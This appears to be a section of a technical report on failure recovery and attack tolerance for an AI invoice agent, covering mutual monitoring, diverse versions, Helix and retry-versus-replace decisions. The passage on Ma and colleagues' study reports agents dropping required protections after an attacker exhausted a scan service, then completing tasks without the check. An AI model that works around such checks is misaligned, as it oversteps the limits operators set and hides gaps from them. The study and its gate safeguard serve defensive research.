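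Kennedy and Sloman (2003), in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, tested distributed monitoring in a simple virtual world called "Treasure", where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and the vehicle "dies" if the total falls below a minimum. Separate modules of condition-action rules control the vehicle's perception, reasoning and other functions. Kennedy and Sloman injected faults into these modules, for example to stop the vehicle from seeing a nearby ditch. They also attacked the modules that detect failures and recover from them.

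A meta-level in this system checks whether the sequence of rules the agent has just used differs from the pattern the meta-level has learned for that activity, and whether the vehicle's situation has unexpectedly worsened. If both occur together, the meta-level diagnoses a failure in the rules involved and replaces the faulty component with a trusted backup.

With two meta-levels, training and operation have three phases:

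1. Both meta-levels observe the object level in a protected environment and learn which rules it normally uses for each activity.
2. The experimenters allow attacks on the object level only. The meta-levels take turns: while one detects and corrects the damage, the other records its reasoning and learns how a working meta-level behaves.
3. The experimenters allow attacks on any part of the system. Each meta-level compares the other's behaviour with what it learned in phase 2, and repairs the other if it has failed.

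This training assumes that a meta-level reasons in much the same way whether it is correcting another meta-level or the object level. Kennedy considers this reasonable because the same components do both jobs.

Kennedy and Sloman report that the system recovered from certain kinds of hostile code that caused wrong decisions, even when some of its monitoring components were disabled. Kennedy calls the later work with mutual monitoring a proof of concept and gives no success rates. Requiring both signs probably prevents many false alarms, but it also lets an attack go unnoticed if it does no visible harm. If an attacker made the invoice agent pay the wrong account, nothing would appear to get worse until the real supplier complained.

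The object levels in this implementation were identical copies, and trusted backups replaced the faulty parts. The experiments demonstrate replacement but provide no evidence about whether diversity helps. A clean copy undoes the damage if an attacker has overwritten a component, but if the attacker got in through a fault in the component's own code, the copy has the same fault and the attacker can get in again.

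### When monitors disagree

Two meta-levels can disagree about which step of the agent's reasoning is wrong, and each may also report that the other has failed. Kennedy suggests that the first meta-level to select a correction should announce it and block the others until the correction has made some progress. This prevents them from immediately undoing each other's work, but they could still alternate between corrections over a longer period.

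This rule is risky during an attack because a meta-level that contains hostile code could act first and do damage quickly. Kennedy therefore uses majority voting. In an implementation with three meta-levels, each monitored the other two, so two working ones could outvote a hostile one. The vote offers no protection if an attacker controls two of them, which is easier to achieve if all three have the same weakness.

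Voting also makes training harder, because each meta-level has to learn how the others normally vote. Kennedy reports that the training worked in a restricted artificial environment but remains a significant challenge for large real systems, where the meta-levels would have to learn in parallel instead of taking turns.

Mutual monitoring uses computing time, and a mistaken intervention can disrupt the agent's work, for instance by making it learn something irrelevant. Kennedy lists these as the main drawbacks but doesn't measure them. The number of monitoring links also grows quickly if every meta-level monitors every other one, from six with three meta-levels to 90 with ten. She suggests removing a link when enough meta-levels agree that it is unproductive.

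Kennedy does think the monitors need to be diverse. If two meta-levels use the same knowledge and methods, neither has grounds to question the other's conclusions. She proposes that one could track which rules the agent uses while the other tracks how the contents of the agent's short-term memory change.

### Applying the probability models to attackers

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability can be used in security because a system's owner is uncertain about when the next new attack will succeed. They answer the common objection that deliberate attacks aren't random events by saying that "deliberate" describes how an attack causes a failure, which doesn't remove the owner's uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to software faults, because nobody knows when the conditions that trigger them will next occur. Engineers once objected to using probability there too, since a program with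 a fault fails every time the same conditions recur.

Littlewood and Strigini treat these probabilities as degrees of belief and acknowledge that they are hard to estimate. Vandalism by large numbers of people produces plenty of data, but past statistics are almost useless for predicting a single attack by a hostile government. Littlewood and Strigini think probabilities are mainly useful for comparing designs and laying out an expert's reasoning so that others can criticise it.

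Littlewood and Strigini's main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack. The pair misses an attack only if both detectors miss it, so the pair fits Littlewood and Miller's formula for two versions built by different methods. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring how well each detector catches each type of attack, because averages across types hide which detectors complement each other.

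Suppose that half of all attacks use malicious files and half use stolen passwords, and that detectors fail independently within each type:

| | Malicious files | Stolen passwords | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A misses | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| Detector B misses | 4% | 40% | 22% |
| Detector C misses | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| A and B both miss | 0.08% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| A and C both miss | 1% | 3.8% | 2.4% |

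C is the worst detector on its own but the best one to pair with A, even if the detectors' failures overlap as much as possible within each attack type. A pair misses no more attacks of a given type than the detector that is better on that type would miss alone, so A and C together miss at most 6% of all attacks. The same calculation for A and B gives a limit of 20%, which is no better than A alone.

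Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control their mix of methods, but the averages assume that this mix stays the same. Attackers who learn that the company uses A and B can switch entirely to stolen passwords, which doubles their success rate from 7.6% to 15.2%. The operator should therefore compare pairs by the success rate of the most effective type of attack against each pair, as well as by the average.

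The same applies to diverse versions of a component. If two versions fail together on one input in a million, an accidental joint failure is rare, but an attacker who finds such an input can cause the failure every time. Against an attacker, the versions protect the system only to the extent that such inputs are hard to find.

### More versions can mean more ways in

Whether spare components help against an attacker depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. The service was meant to continue as long as at least one of the 13 worked.

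| Attack | Effort compared with attacking a single server |
|---|---|
| Physically attacking all the sites | Nearly 13 times as much |
| Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server | 13 times as much |
| Flooding all the servers with traffic from hijacked computers | Less than 13 times as much, since attackers can cheaply hijack more computers |
| Using a back door that exists in every server | Hardly any more |
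| Corrupting one server in a way that subverts the whole set | No more |

Diverse software helps against a back door shared by the servers. It may make an attack easier when one weakness in any server is enough for the attacker, because each different program may add a new weakness.

Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022), in *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods*, acknowledge this problem for confidential data. They adapt voting, recovery blocks and similar schemes to withstand attacks, and warn that redundant components increase the attack surface (the places where an attacker could get in).

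Suppose three versions of a component each have a 5% chance of being breached in a year, and all three read the same confidential invoices. If the versions are identical and breaching one breaches them all, an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to control the vote and steal the invoices. If they are diverse and breaches are independent, the chance of breaching the two versions needed to control the vote falls to 0.7%. But the chance of stealing the invoices rises to 14%, because breaching any one version is enough.

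A designer can reduce this risk by giving each version only the data it needs. For example, a version that only reads dates doesn't need a supplier's bank details. Littlewood and Strigini also mention secret sharing, which limits what an attacker can learn by breaching some of the servers and keeps the data available if some are damaged.

Different programs can still share other weaknesses. Di Giandomenico and colleagues point out that an attacker can cut off every component at one site by attacking the site's network. If the same security policies apply to all the components, an attacker who deceives the staff may be able to breach them all. Operators can defend against these attacks by spreading components over several sites with separate connections and having different people administer them under different rules.

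### Shared weaknesses in operating systems

Running a component on two operating systems adds diversity without requiring a second version of the component, but the two systems may share vulnerabilities. Di Giandomenico and colleagues cite work by Garcia and colleagues, who studied attacks on operating systems and proposed designs to cope with shared vulnerabilities.

An operator can compare two systems by counting how many known vulnerabilities affect both. Suppose one system has 200 and ten of them also affect the other. An attack using one of the 200 at random has a 5% chance of working on the second system. But an attacker who wants to breach both will choose one of the ten, so in addition to the percentage, the operator needs to know whether any of those ten are unpatched and usable over the network.

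### Automatically generated variants

Software can also generate variants of a program automatically. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (Coffman and Gearhart, 2019) examines compilers that translate the same source code into a different executable program each time, for instance by adding useless instructions or changing the order of functions. The aim is to make an attacker do new work for each target instead of reusing one attack on every copy. Coffman and Gearhart expect the work per target to decrease as the attacker learns what the variants have in common.

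To measure this overlap, Coffman and Gearhart compiled 100 variants of programs from a standard collection of over 100 small utilities. They counted gadgets, short pieces of a program's own code that many attacks chain together. An attack built from gadgets works unchanged on another variant only if the same gadgets are at the same addresses. When the compiler shuffled the order of functions, 26% of gadgets survived across two variants and about 8% across larger groups. Every other technique eventually left fewer than 5%.

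Even a small percentage of surviving gadgets may be enough for an attacker. If a program has 2,000 gadgets and 3% survive, the attacker has 60 to choose from, and many attacks need only 10 to 20. But the attacker needs the right ones, so Coffman and Gearhart describe the techniques as on the threshold of preventing such attacks.

These compilers preserve what the program does, including its mistakes. Every variant of the invoice agent's date reader would still read 04/03/2026 as 3 April. Automatically generated variants can therefore defend against attacks that depend on how the code is arranged, but not against a supplier who exploits the month-first rule.

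### Helix: changing variants and automatic patches

*Moving Target Defenses in the Helix Self-Regenerative Architecture* (Le Goues, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2013) describes Helix, a system that keeps changing a program while it runs and also tries to patch the vulnerabilities that attackers target.

One defence encrypts a program's instructions with a random key and decrypts each instruction just before running it. If an attacker injects code without knowing the key, the code decrypts to random instructions, which will probably crash the program. Earlier systems that chose a key only at start-up were vulnerable to attackers who worked it out piece by piece. If an attacker can test each byte of a four-byte key separately, finding the key takes at most 1,024 attempts, compared with about 4.3 billion if they have to guess the whole key at once.

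Helix changes the key every 100 milliseconds. In an earlier attack of this kind, each attempt took about 20 milliseconds, so an attacker would get about five attempts before having to start again. An attacker with many computers could, however, make attempts in parallel. In Le Goues and colleagues' model, changing the key after every fourth attempt instead of every hundredth lowers the probability of a successful attack by a factor of about a million. Programs ran 14% slower on average under Helix, almost entirely because of the software that decrypts and runs the instructions.

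Changing the key helps much less against an attacker who guesses the whole key. With a fixed key, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and has to try half of the possible keys on average. If the key changes after every guess, the attacker can't rule out any keys, and the average number of guesses doubles. Le Goues and colleagues say the benefit is at most a factor of two.

Failed attacks also provide information for a repair. When Helix detects one, its GenProg component searches for a patch by creating and testing many altered versions of the program, using the evolutionary method of Weimer, Forrest and colleagues. Helix then installs a patched version and starts changing its variants too. An attacker who uses a vulnerability for something minor may therefore cause Helix to close it before another attacker can use it for something worse. Le Goues and colleagues report repairing real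 programs on rented cloud computers for less than $8 per bug.

Changing the key and patching the fault complement each other. Changing the key can stop injected code from taking control before a patch exists, but the attacker can still make the program unavailable by crashing it repeatedly until a patch removes the fault.

### When recovery skips a security check

An attacker may not need to breach any component if making one unavailable leads the agent to work around it. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. Without changing the agent's instructions or tools, an attacker uses up the scanning service's shared quota, so the scan fails. The agent then finds another way to upload the report and completes its task without the scan.

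Ma and colleagues tested seven language models on 12 tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying databases. Each task required a protection, such as backing up a file before changing it. In some runs they made the protection service fail, in others they introduced faults at random, and in the rest they introduced none.

| | No faults | Random faults | Faults in the protection service |
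|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that lacked a required protection | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Runs that dropped a protection after a fault | – | 3.6% | 16.5% |

The results for random and targeted faults differ partly because fewer of the random-fault runs encountered a fault. Agents also skipped protections in a third of the runs without any faults, so failures made an existing problem worse. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a targeted fault, but only because it ignored protections from the start in 25 of 36 runs. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs.

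Agents dropped a protection after a fault in 50 runs, and in 39 of those they still completed the task. An operator who checked only whether the agent had finished would have missed those 39.

Clearer error messages didn't reliably help. In another 1,296 runs with four models, agents dropped protections about as often when the service reported a definite failure as when it reported an unknown result. In 68 runs, an agent continued with an unprotected operation even after a tool had given it verified evidence that the check had not succeeded. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, dropped protections in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times.

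### Keeping the requirement when the plan changes

Ma and colleagues' safeguard, ARGUS, separates what must be true before an action from the steps the agent uses to make it true. It has three parts:

1. A record of requirements, which neither a tool failure nor a new plan can remove. It ties evidence to a particular case, so a scan counts only for the exact file contents and destination it covered.
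2. A validator that tries out a proposed recovery plan on copies of the data. It would accept a plan that copies a file and then changes it, but reject one that changes the file first, because the original would be lost.
3. A gate that checks the requirements again immediately before each sensitive action, whichever tool the agent uses.

Ma and colleagues compared agents without a safeguard, agents with a gate that only blocked unsafe actions, and agents with a gate that also received guidance on how to meet the requirements. Across 864 planned runs, they observed 97 losses of protection in agents without a safeguard and none in the 576 runs with a gate. A gate should prevent these losses if every sensitive action passes through it, so the result mainly confirms that the gate worked in these tests.

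Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When the protection service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with its protections intact under blocking alone, and 35 of 35 with guidance. The gain for GPT-4o mini is less certain, and Qwen Plus improved less. The agents executed only 21 validator-approved plans, so Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit more to the gate and the guidance than to plan validation.

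Permissions can also change while an agent is recovering. In scripted tests, Ma and colleagues withdrew or altered an agent's authorisation after the agent had made a plan. A version of ARGUS that relied on the original authorisation allowed all 112 outdated actions, while one that checked the current authorisation before each action rejected them all.

ARGUS can enforce only the requirements someone has written down, and it can't stop actions that bypass the gate. For example, the invoice agent might be required to confirm a bank account with the supplier register before paying into it. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a new account number and overloads the register. A gate at the bank connection would hold the payment even if the agent switched payment tools. The clerk could then confirm the account by calling the supplier on a number already on file, not the one printed on the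 invoice.

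## Choosing between repair and replacement

After diagnosing a failure, an operator has to decide what to try first and when to give up on it. Before any failure, the operator can also choose to spend money on spares, testing or a clearer specification.

### Five questions

The operator should first hold back any action that nobody can undo, such as a payment. Five questions then narrow the choice:

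1. Does the fault persist? If the conditions behind the failure have probably passed, retry. If the same input keeps producing the same wrong output, another attempt needs something new, such as a hint or a different component.
2. Can the component carry out its own correction? A language model that skipped a step may follow a hint. The invoice agent's date reader can't, and nobody should ask a component that an attacker controls. In those cases another component or a person has to make the correction.
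3. Does a failed attempt do harm? A second copy of a payment instruction may pay a supplier twice. The greater the harm, the fewer attempts the operator can afford.
4. Is there a diverse spare, and has anyone tested it on inputs that defeat the main component? If not, a clerk doing the work by hand is often a safer stopgap than an untested program.
5. Is the specification itself wrong? If so, neither repair nor replacement works, and a person has to change it.

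The last question, whether the specification is right, overrides the others. A component that correctly follows a wrong specification will still follow it after a retry, and so will a diverse component that another team built to the same specification. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, warns that relying too much on diverse software can produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". The specification may be wrong if people who know the business read it and disagree about the right output, or if they agree with each other but not with the specification.

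The operator may also need both kinds of correction. If a fault persists and the spare isn't ready, the operator can have another component correct the errors until the spare is ready.

### When to stop retrying

Each failed retry is evidence that the fault is persistent, and this evidence can build up quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault is transient with probability 0.7. A retry uses 1 unit of resources and succeeds with probability 0.9 if the fault is transient and 0.05 if it is persistent. Replacing the component uses 10 units and succeeds with probability 0.6.

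Out of 1,000 such failures, 700 are transient and 300 are persistent. The first retry fixes 630 of the transient ones and 15 of the persistent ones. Of the 355 that remain, 70 are transient, so the chance that a remaining failure is transient is about 20%, down from 70% before the retry.

The cost per expected recovery is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If each failed attempt also does harm equivalent to 5 units of cost, the expected cost of an attempt increases by 5 multiplied by its chance of failure.

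| Next attempt | Chance that the fault is transient | Chance of success | Cost per expected recovery | The same, if failed attempts do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retry | 70% | 64.5% | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Retry after one failure | 20% | 21.8% | 4.6 | 22.6 |
| Retry after two failures | 2.5% | 7.1% | 14.0 | 79.0 |
| Retry after three failures | 0.3% | 5.2% | 19.1 | 109.7 |
| Replacement | | 60% | 16.7 | 20.0 |

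Without harm, the operator should replace the component after three failed retries, because a fourth would cost 19.1 per expected recovery, compared with 16.7 for replacement. With harm, the operator should replace it after one failed retry.

Comparing these ratios shows which order of attempts has the lower average cost. Suppose the operator tries A and B in turn, stopping once one succeeds. Trying A first costs *c*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*c*<sub>B</sub> on average, and trying B first costs *c*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)*c*<sub>A</sub>. The first sum is smaller exactly when *c*<sub>A</sub>/*p*<sub>A</sub> is smaller than *c*<sub>B</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub>. In the example without harm, following the rule costs about 4.2 per failure and fixes 90% of failures, while replacing the component immediately costs 10 and fixes 60%.

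The 0.7 is a guess, and real figures vary widely. The fault reports that Iannillo and colleagues classified, which over-represent persistent faults, suggest about 0.09. At that figure, the operator should replace the component after one failed retry. Gray's count of print-spooler failures suggests a figure nearer 0.99, but even then the operator should stop after five retries.

The rule assumes that the spare's chance of success stays at 0.6 however many retries have failed. After several failures the input is probably a hard one, so the operator needs the spare's success rate from tests on hard inputs. If that rate is only 30%, replacement costs 33.3 per expected recovery, while retries never cost more than 20. An operator following the rule would then retry forever, and so needs a third option, handing the task to a person. Even with the original figures, a clerk who always succeeds at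 a cost of 15 would be a better choice than the replacement.

The rule also accounts only for the current failure. A retry fixes one invoice, but a new date reader fixes later ones too, which is a reason to replace a persistently faulty component sooner. However, the new component may introduce its own faults.

An overloaded service will probably still be overloaded a second later, so waiting may help more than retrying immediately. The rule also works only if the operator can recognise success. The date reader returns a plausible date every time, so an agent that retried until it got one would accept the first one even if it was wrong.

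### One good version or several ordinary ones

Before anything fails, a company with a fixed budget can buy one very good component, or buy several ordinary ones and combine their outputs by voting. Hatton argued for using several in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997), especially where failures are expensive.

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises and tests Hatton's argument. Hatton accepted that versions share failures, but still expected a two-out-of-three vote among ordinary programs to reduce failures more than the same effort spent on a single state-of-the-art program. He also concluded that this advantage grows as the required reliability rises. That conclusion depends on the assumption that voting helps by a larger factor when the individual programs are better.

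Littlewood and colleagues checked this assumption against two experiments. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. For NASA's 20 programs, they compared six conditions with different simulated sensor failures.

| Programs | Failures per million, one program | How many times less often a vote of three failed |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 | 698 | 19 |
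| Without the worst 4 | 191 | 7 |
| Without the worst 10 | 58 | 59 |
| Without the worst 16 | 12 | 54 |
| NASA, condition with most failures | 28,928 | 12 |
| NASA, second most | 6,387 | 64 |
| NASA, third most | 472 | 3.4 |
| NASA, fewest | 38 | 2.1 |

With all of Knight and Leveson's programs, a single program would have to fail less than 1/19 as often as the average program to be more reliable than the vote. In NASA's most reliable condition, failing one-third as often as the average would be enough.

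The first set of results broadly supports Hatton and the second suggests the opposite, but neither is a clean test. Six of Knight and Leveson's programs never failed, so removing the worst ones left a growing share of perfect programs, and a vote with two perfect programs can't fail. NASA's programs stayed the same while the conditions changed, so those figures don't show the effect of better development. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was about this question. Their preliminary modelling showed that overlap between failures can rise or fall as programs improve. They conclude that nobody can assume that diversity will always be more cost-effective.

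According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha asked in 2001 whether a team with limited time and money should spend it all on one program or divide it among three. He concluded that one program was almost always the better choice.

The disagreement depends largely on how much extra effort improves a single program. Bishop gives a formula that helps find the break-even point. If each version has a probability *p* of containing no faults, at least two out of three are fault-free with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). When *p* is 50%, the result is also 50%, so adding two more versions gains nothing by this measure. When *p* is 90%, the result is 97.2%, so spending the same money on one version is better only if it raises that version's chance of being fault-free above that.

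This formula undervalues voting, because faulty versions can still outvote each other's errors if their faults differ. In one experiment with 12 flight-control programs, seven (58%) were fault-free after a first acceptance test and 11 (92%) after a second. Without the second test, voting would have raised the chance of a fault-free majority only to about 62%. Even so, votes among the less-tested programs failed about 13 times less often than single programs did. Bishop doesn't give the cost of the second test, so we can't tell from these figures whether the test or voting was better value for money.

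### Spending on the specification instead

Neither testing nor adding versions protects well against faults in the specification. Bishop describes an experiment with three reactor-protection programs in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Ten of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing were specification faults, so testing had apparently removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of these 12. In ten cases, two of the three programs had the same fault.

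A clear specification also reduces the work of writing each version. In NASA's experiment, each team sent the project's coordinator an average of 150 questions, compared with 11 in a later experiment by other researchers.

Bishop therefore suggests that diversity may make more sense at a higher level, with a second system that protects against the same danger in a different way. For the invoice agent, this could be the rule that blocks payments without a matching unpaid delivery. It would catch some wrong payments even if every date reader followed the same mistaken instructions. He considers diverse versions a reasonable choice when no such second system is possible and the requirements are well established, as in railway signalling.

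### What cheap AI-generated versions change

AI coding agents greatly reduce the work of writing another version, but they don't supply the correct answers needed to test it. Many versions also fail the first tests. Nogueira and colleagues, for example, discarded 40.8% of their programs at that stage.

Even when extra versions are cheap, Hatton's question of whether to use several versions or one good one remains. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, votes among programs from the most reliable pair of models succeeded 97% of the time, while programs from GPT-OSS, one of that pair, succeeded 98% of the time without voting. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the best single model before paying for several, which is sound advice if the operator can tell which model is best for the task.

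A second version can be useful even if it never goes into service, because developers can find faults by investigating disagreements between the two versions. Bishop reports that this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults in one set of reactor-protection programs. It found fewer than half of the faults in a second experiment and two thirds in a third, about as many as other methods found.

Testing has to be repeated when a program's inputs change, because its failure rate depends on them. In Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), Derek Jones reran four of Ron and colleagues' AI-written programs on radar points that lay closer together. Three of the programs failed more often, at up to 3.9 times their original rate, and the fourth failed less often. An operator who tested a spare on last year's invoices therefore needs to test it again when the mix of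 suppliers changes.

Spare components also have running costs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that every added intrusion detector brings false alarms, ownership costs and extra computing. A spare date reader needs an adapter, updates and regular trial runs.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the main component has four persistent failures a year, each costing €400 unless a spare takes over. A spare that works in 60% of these cases saves €960 a year. Its upkeep costs €600 a year, and the company expects to keep it for five years.

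| | Built by people for €2,000 | Built by an AI agent for €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost, including upkeep | €1,000 | €620 |
| Net yearly benefit if the spare works in 60% of cases | −€40 | €340 |
| Net yearly benefit if it works in 30% of cases | −€520 | −€140 |

Cheap code makes the good spare worth keeping, but not one that shares most of the main component's failures.

### Applying the procedure to four failures

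Suppose first that the invoice agent sends a payment instruction and the bank's system times out. The fault may well clear up without intervention, although many timeouts don't. In Iannillo and colleagues' fault reports, 16% of the delays and missing responses with a clear pattern were intermittent, compared with 7% of explicit errors. If about 17% of timeouts do clear up and the other figures in the retry example stay the same, the rule allows two retries.

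Before each retry, the agent should ask the bank whether it has already received the instruction. If the bank can't answer, the agent should resend only with the same unique payment number. It should also wait between attempts, which does little harm if the payment isn't due for a week. If both retries fail and the due date is close, the clerk can use another payment route after confirming that the first instruction won't still go through.

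The date reader's fault persists, so retrying won't help. The clerk should install the country-based reader once it has passed its tests. Until then, the agent can compare dates with delivery notes and hold any invoice that has no delivery note. The clerk should also check that the specification includes a rule for determining the order of day and month. Without one, the next developer may make the same assumption as the last.

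A compromised component is one that an attacker has altered or taken over. Retrying it gives the attacker another opportunity, so the operator should disconnect it immediately and keep a copy as evidence. The component shouldn't take part in its own diagnosis, and the operator should check its logs against records kept elsewhere before trusting them. A clean copy would have the same security hole, so the operator needs to close the hole or install a diverse component that doesn't have it. The operator also needs to replace any password or key that the old component could read, because the attacker may be able to use it to get back in without the hole. If no safe replacement exists, the clerk should process the invoices by hand.

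An ambiguous instruction is a fault in the specification. Suppose a manager tells the agent to "hold payments to Hartley until the dispute is settled". Hartley has sent five invoices, and the dispute concerns only one. The agent could hold one payment or all five, and its choice might change from one attempt to the next. A second model might choose differently, but neither model has enough information to determine what the manager meant, so both could be wrong even if they agreed.

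A disagreement can still be a useful warning. In an experiment that Bishop describes, three teams interpreted an unclear specification, and five of the resulting faults each appeared in only one program, so comparing the programs could reveal them. Two other faults each appeared in two programs. For the Hartley instruction, the agent should hold all five payments if none is due yet and ask the manager. Someone should then add the manager's answer to the agent's written rules so that any replacement has it too.

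### Checks before resuming service

Whichever correction the operator chooses, the agent shouldn't go straight back to unsupervised work. The operator should run these checks first:

1. Repeat the original failure. The input that caused it should now give the right result, and the old component should still get it wrong. If the old component now gets it right too, the diagnosis may be mistaken.
2. Test on recent inputs. Littlewood and colleagues stress that tests predict reliability in use only if they resemble that use. The sample should include the kinds of input that caused trouble before.
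3. Reconcile the records with the outside world. The bank's list of payments should match the agent's, with no instruction still waiting to go out twice.
4. Test the alarms. Feed the agent a deliberately wrong date in a protected copy of the system and confirm that someone or something notices.
5. Confirm that every required protection is active, including any that the operator or the agent bypassed during recovery.
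6. Agree on who can stop the agent, what would make them do so and what will take over.

The agent can then restart on a small share of the work. For example, it might process 100 low-value invoices while the clerk checks each result before payment. A component that gets 3% of invoices wrong has about a 95% chance of making at least one error in 100, but the chance is only about 40% if its error rate is 0.5%. The clerk should therefore continue to check a sample after the agent resumes its full workload.
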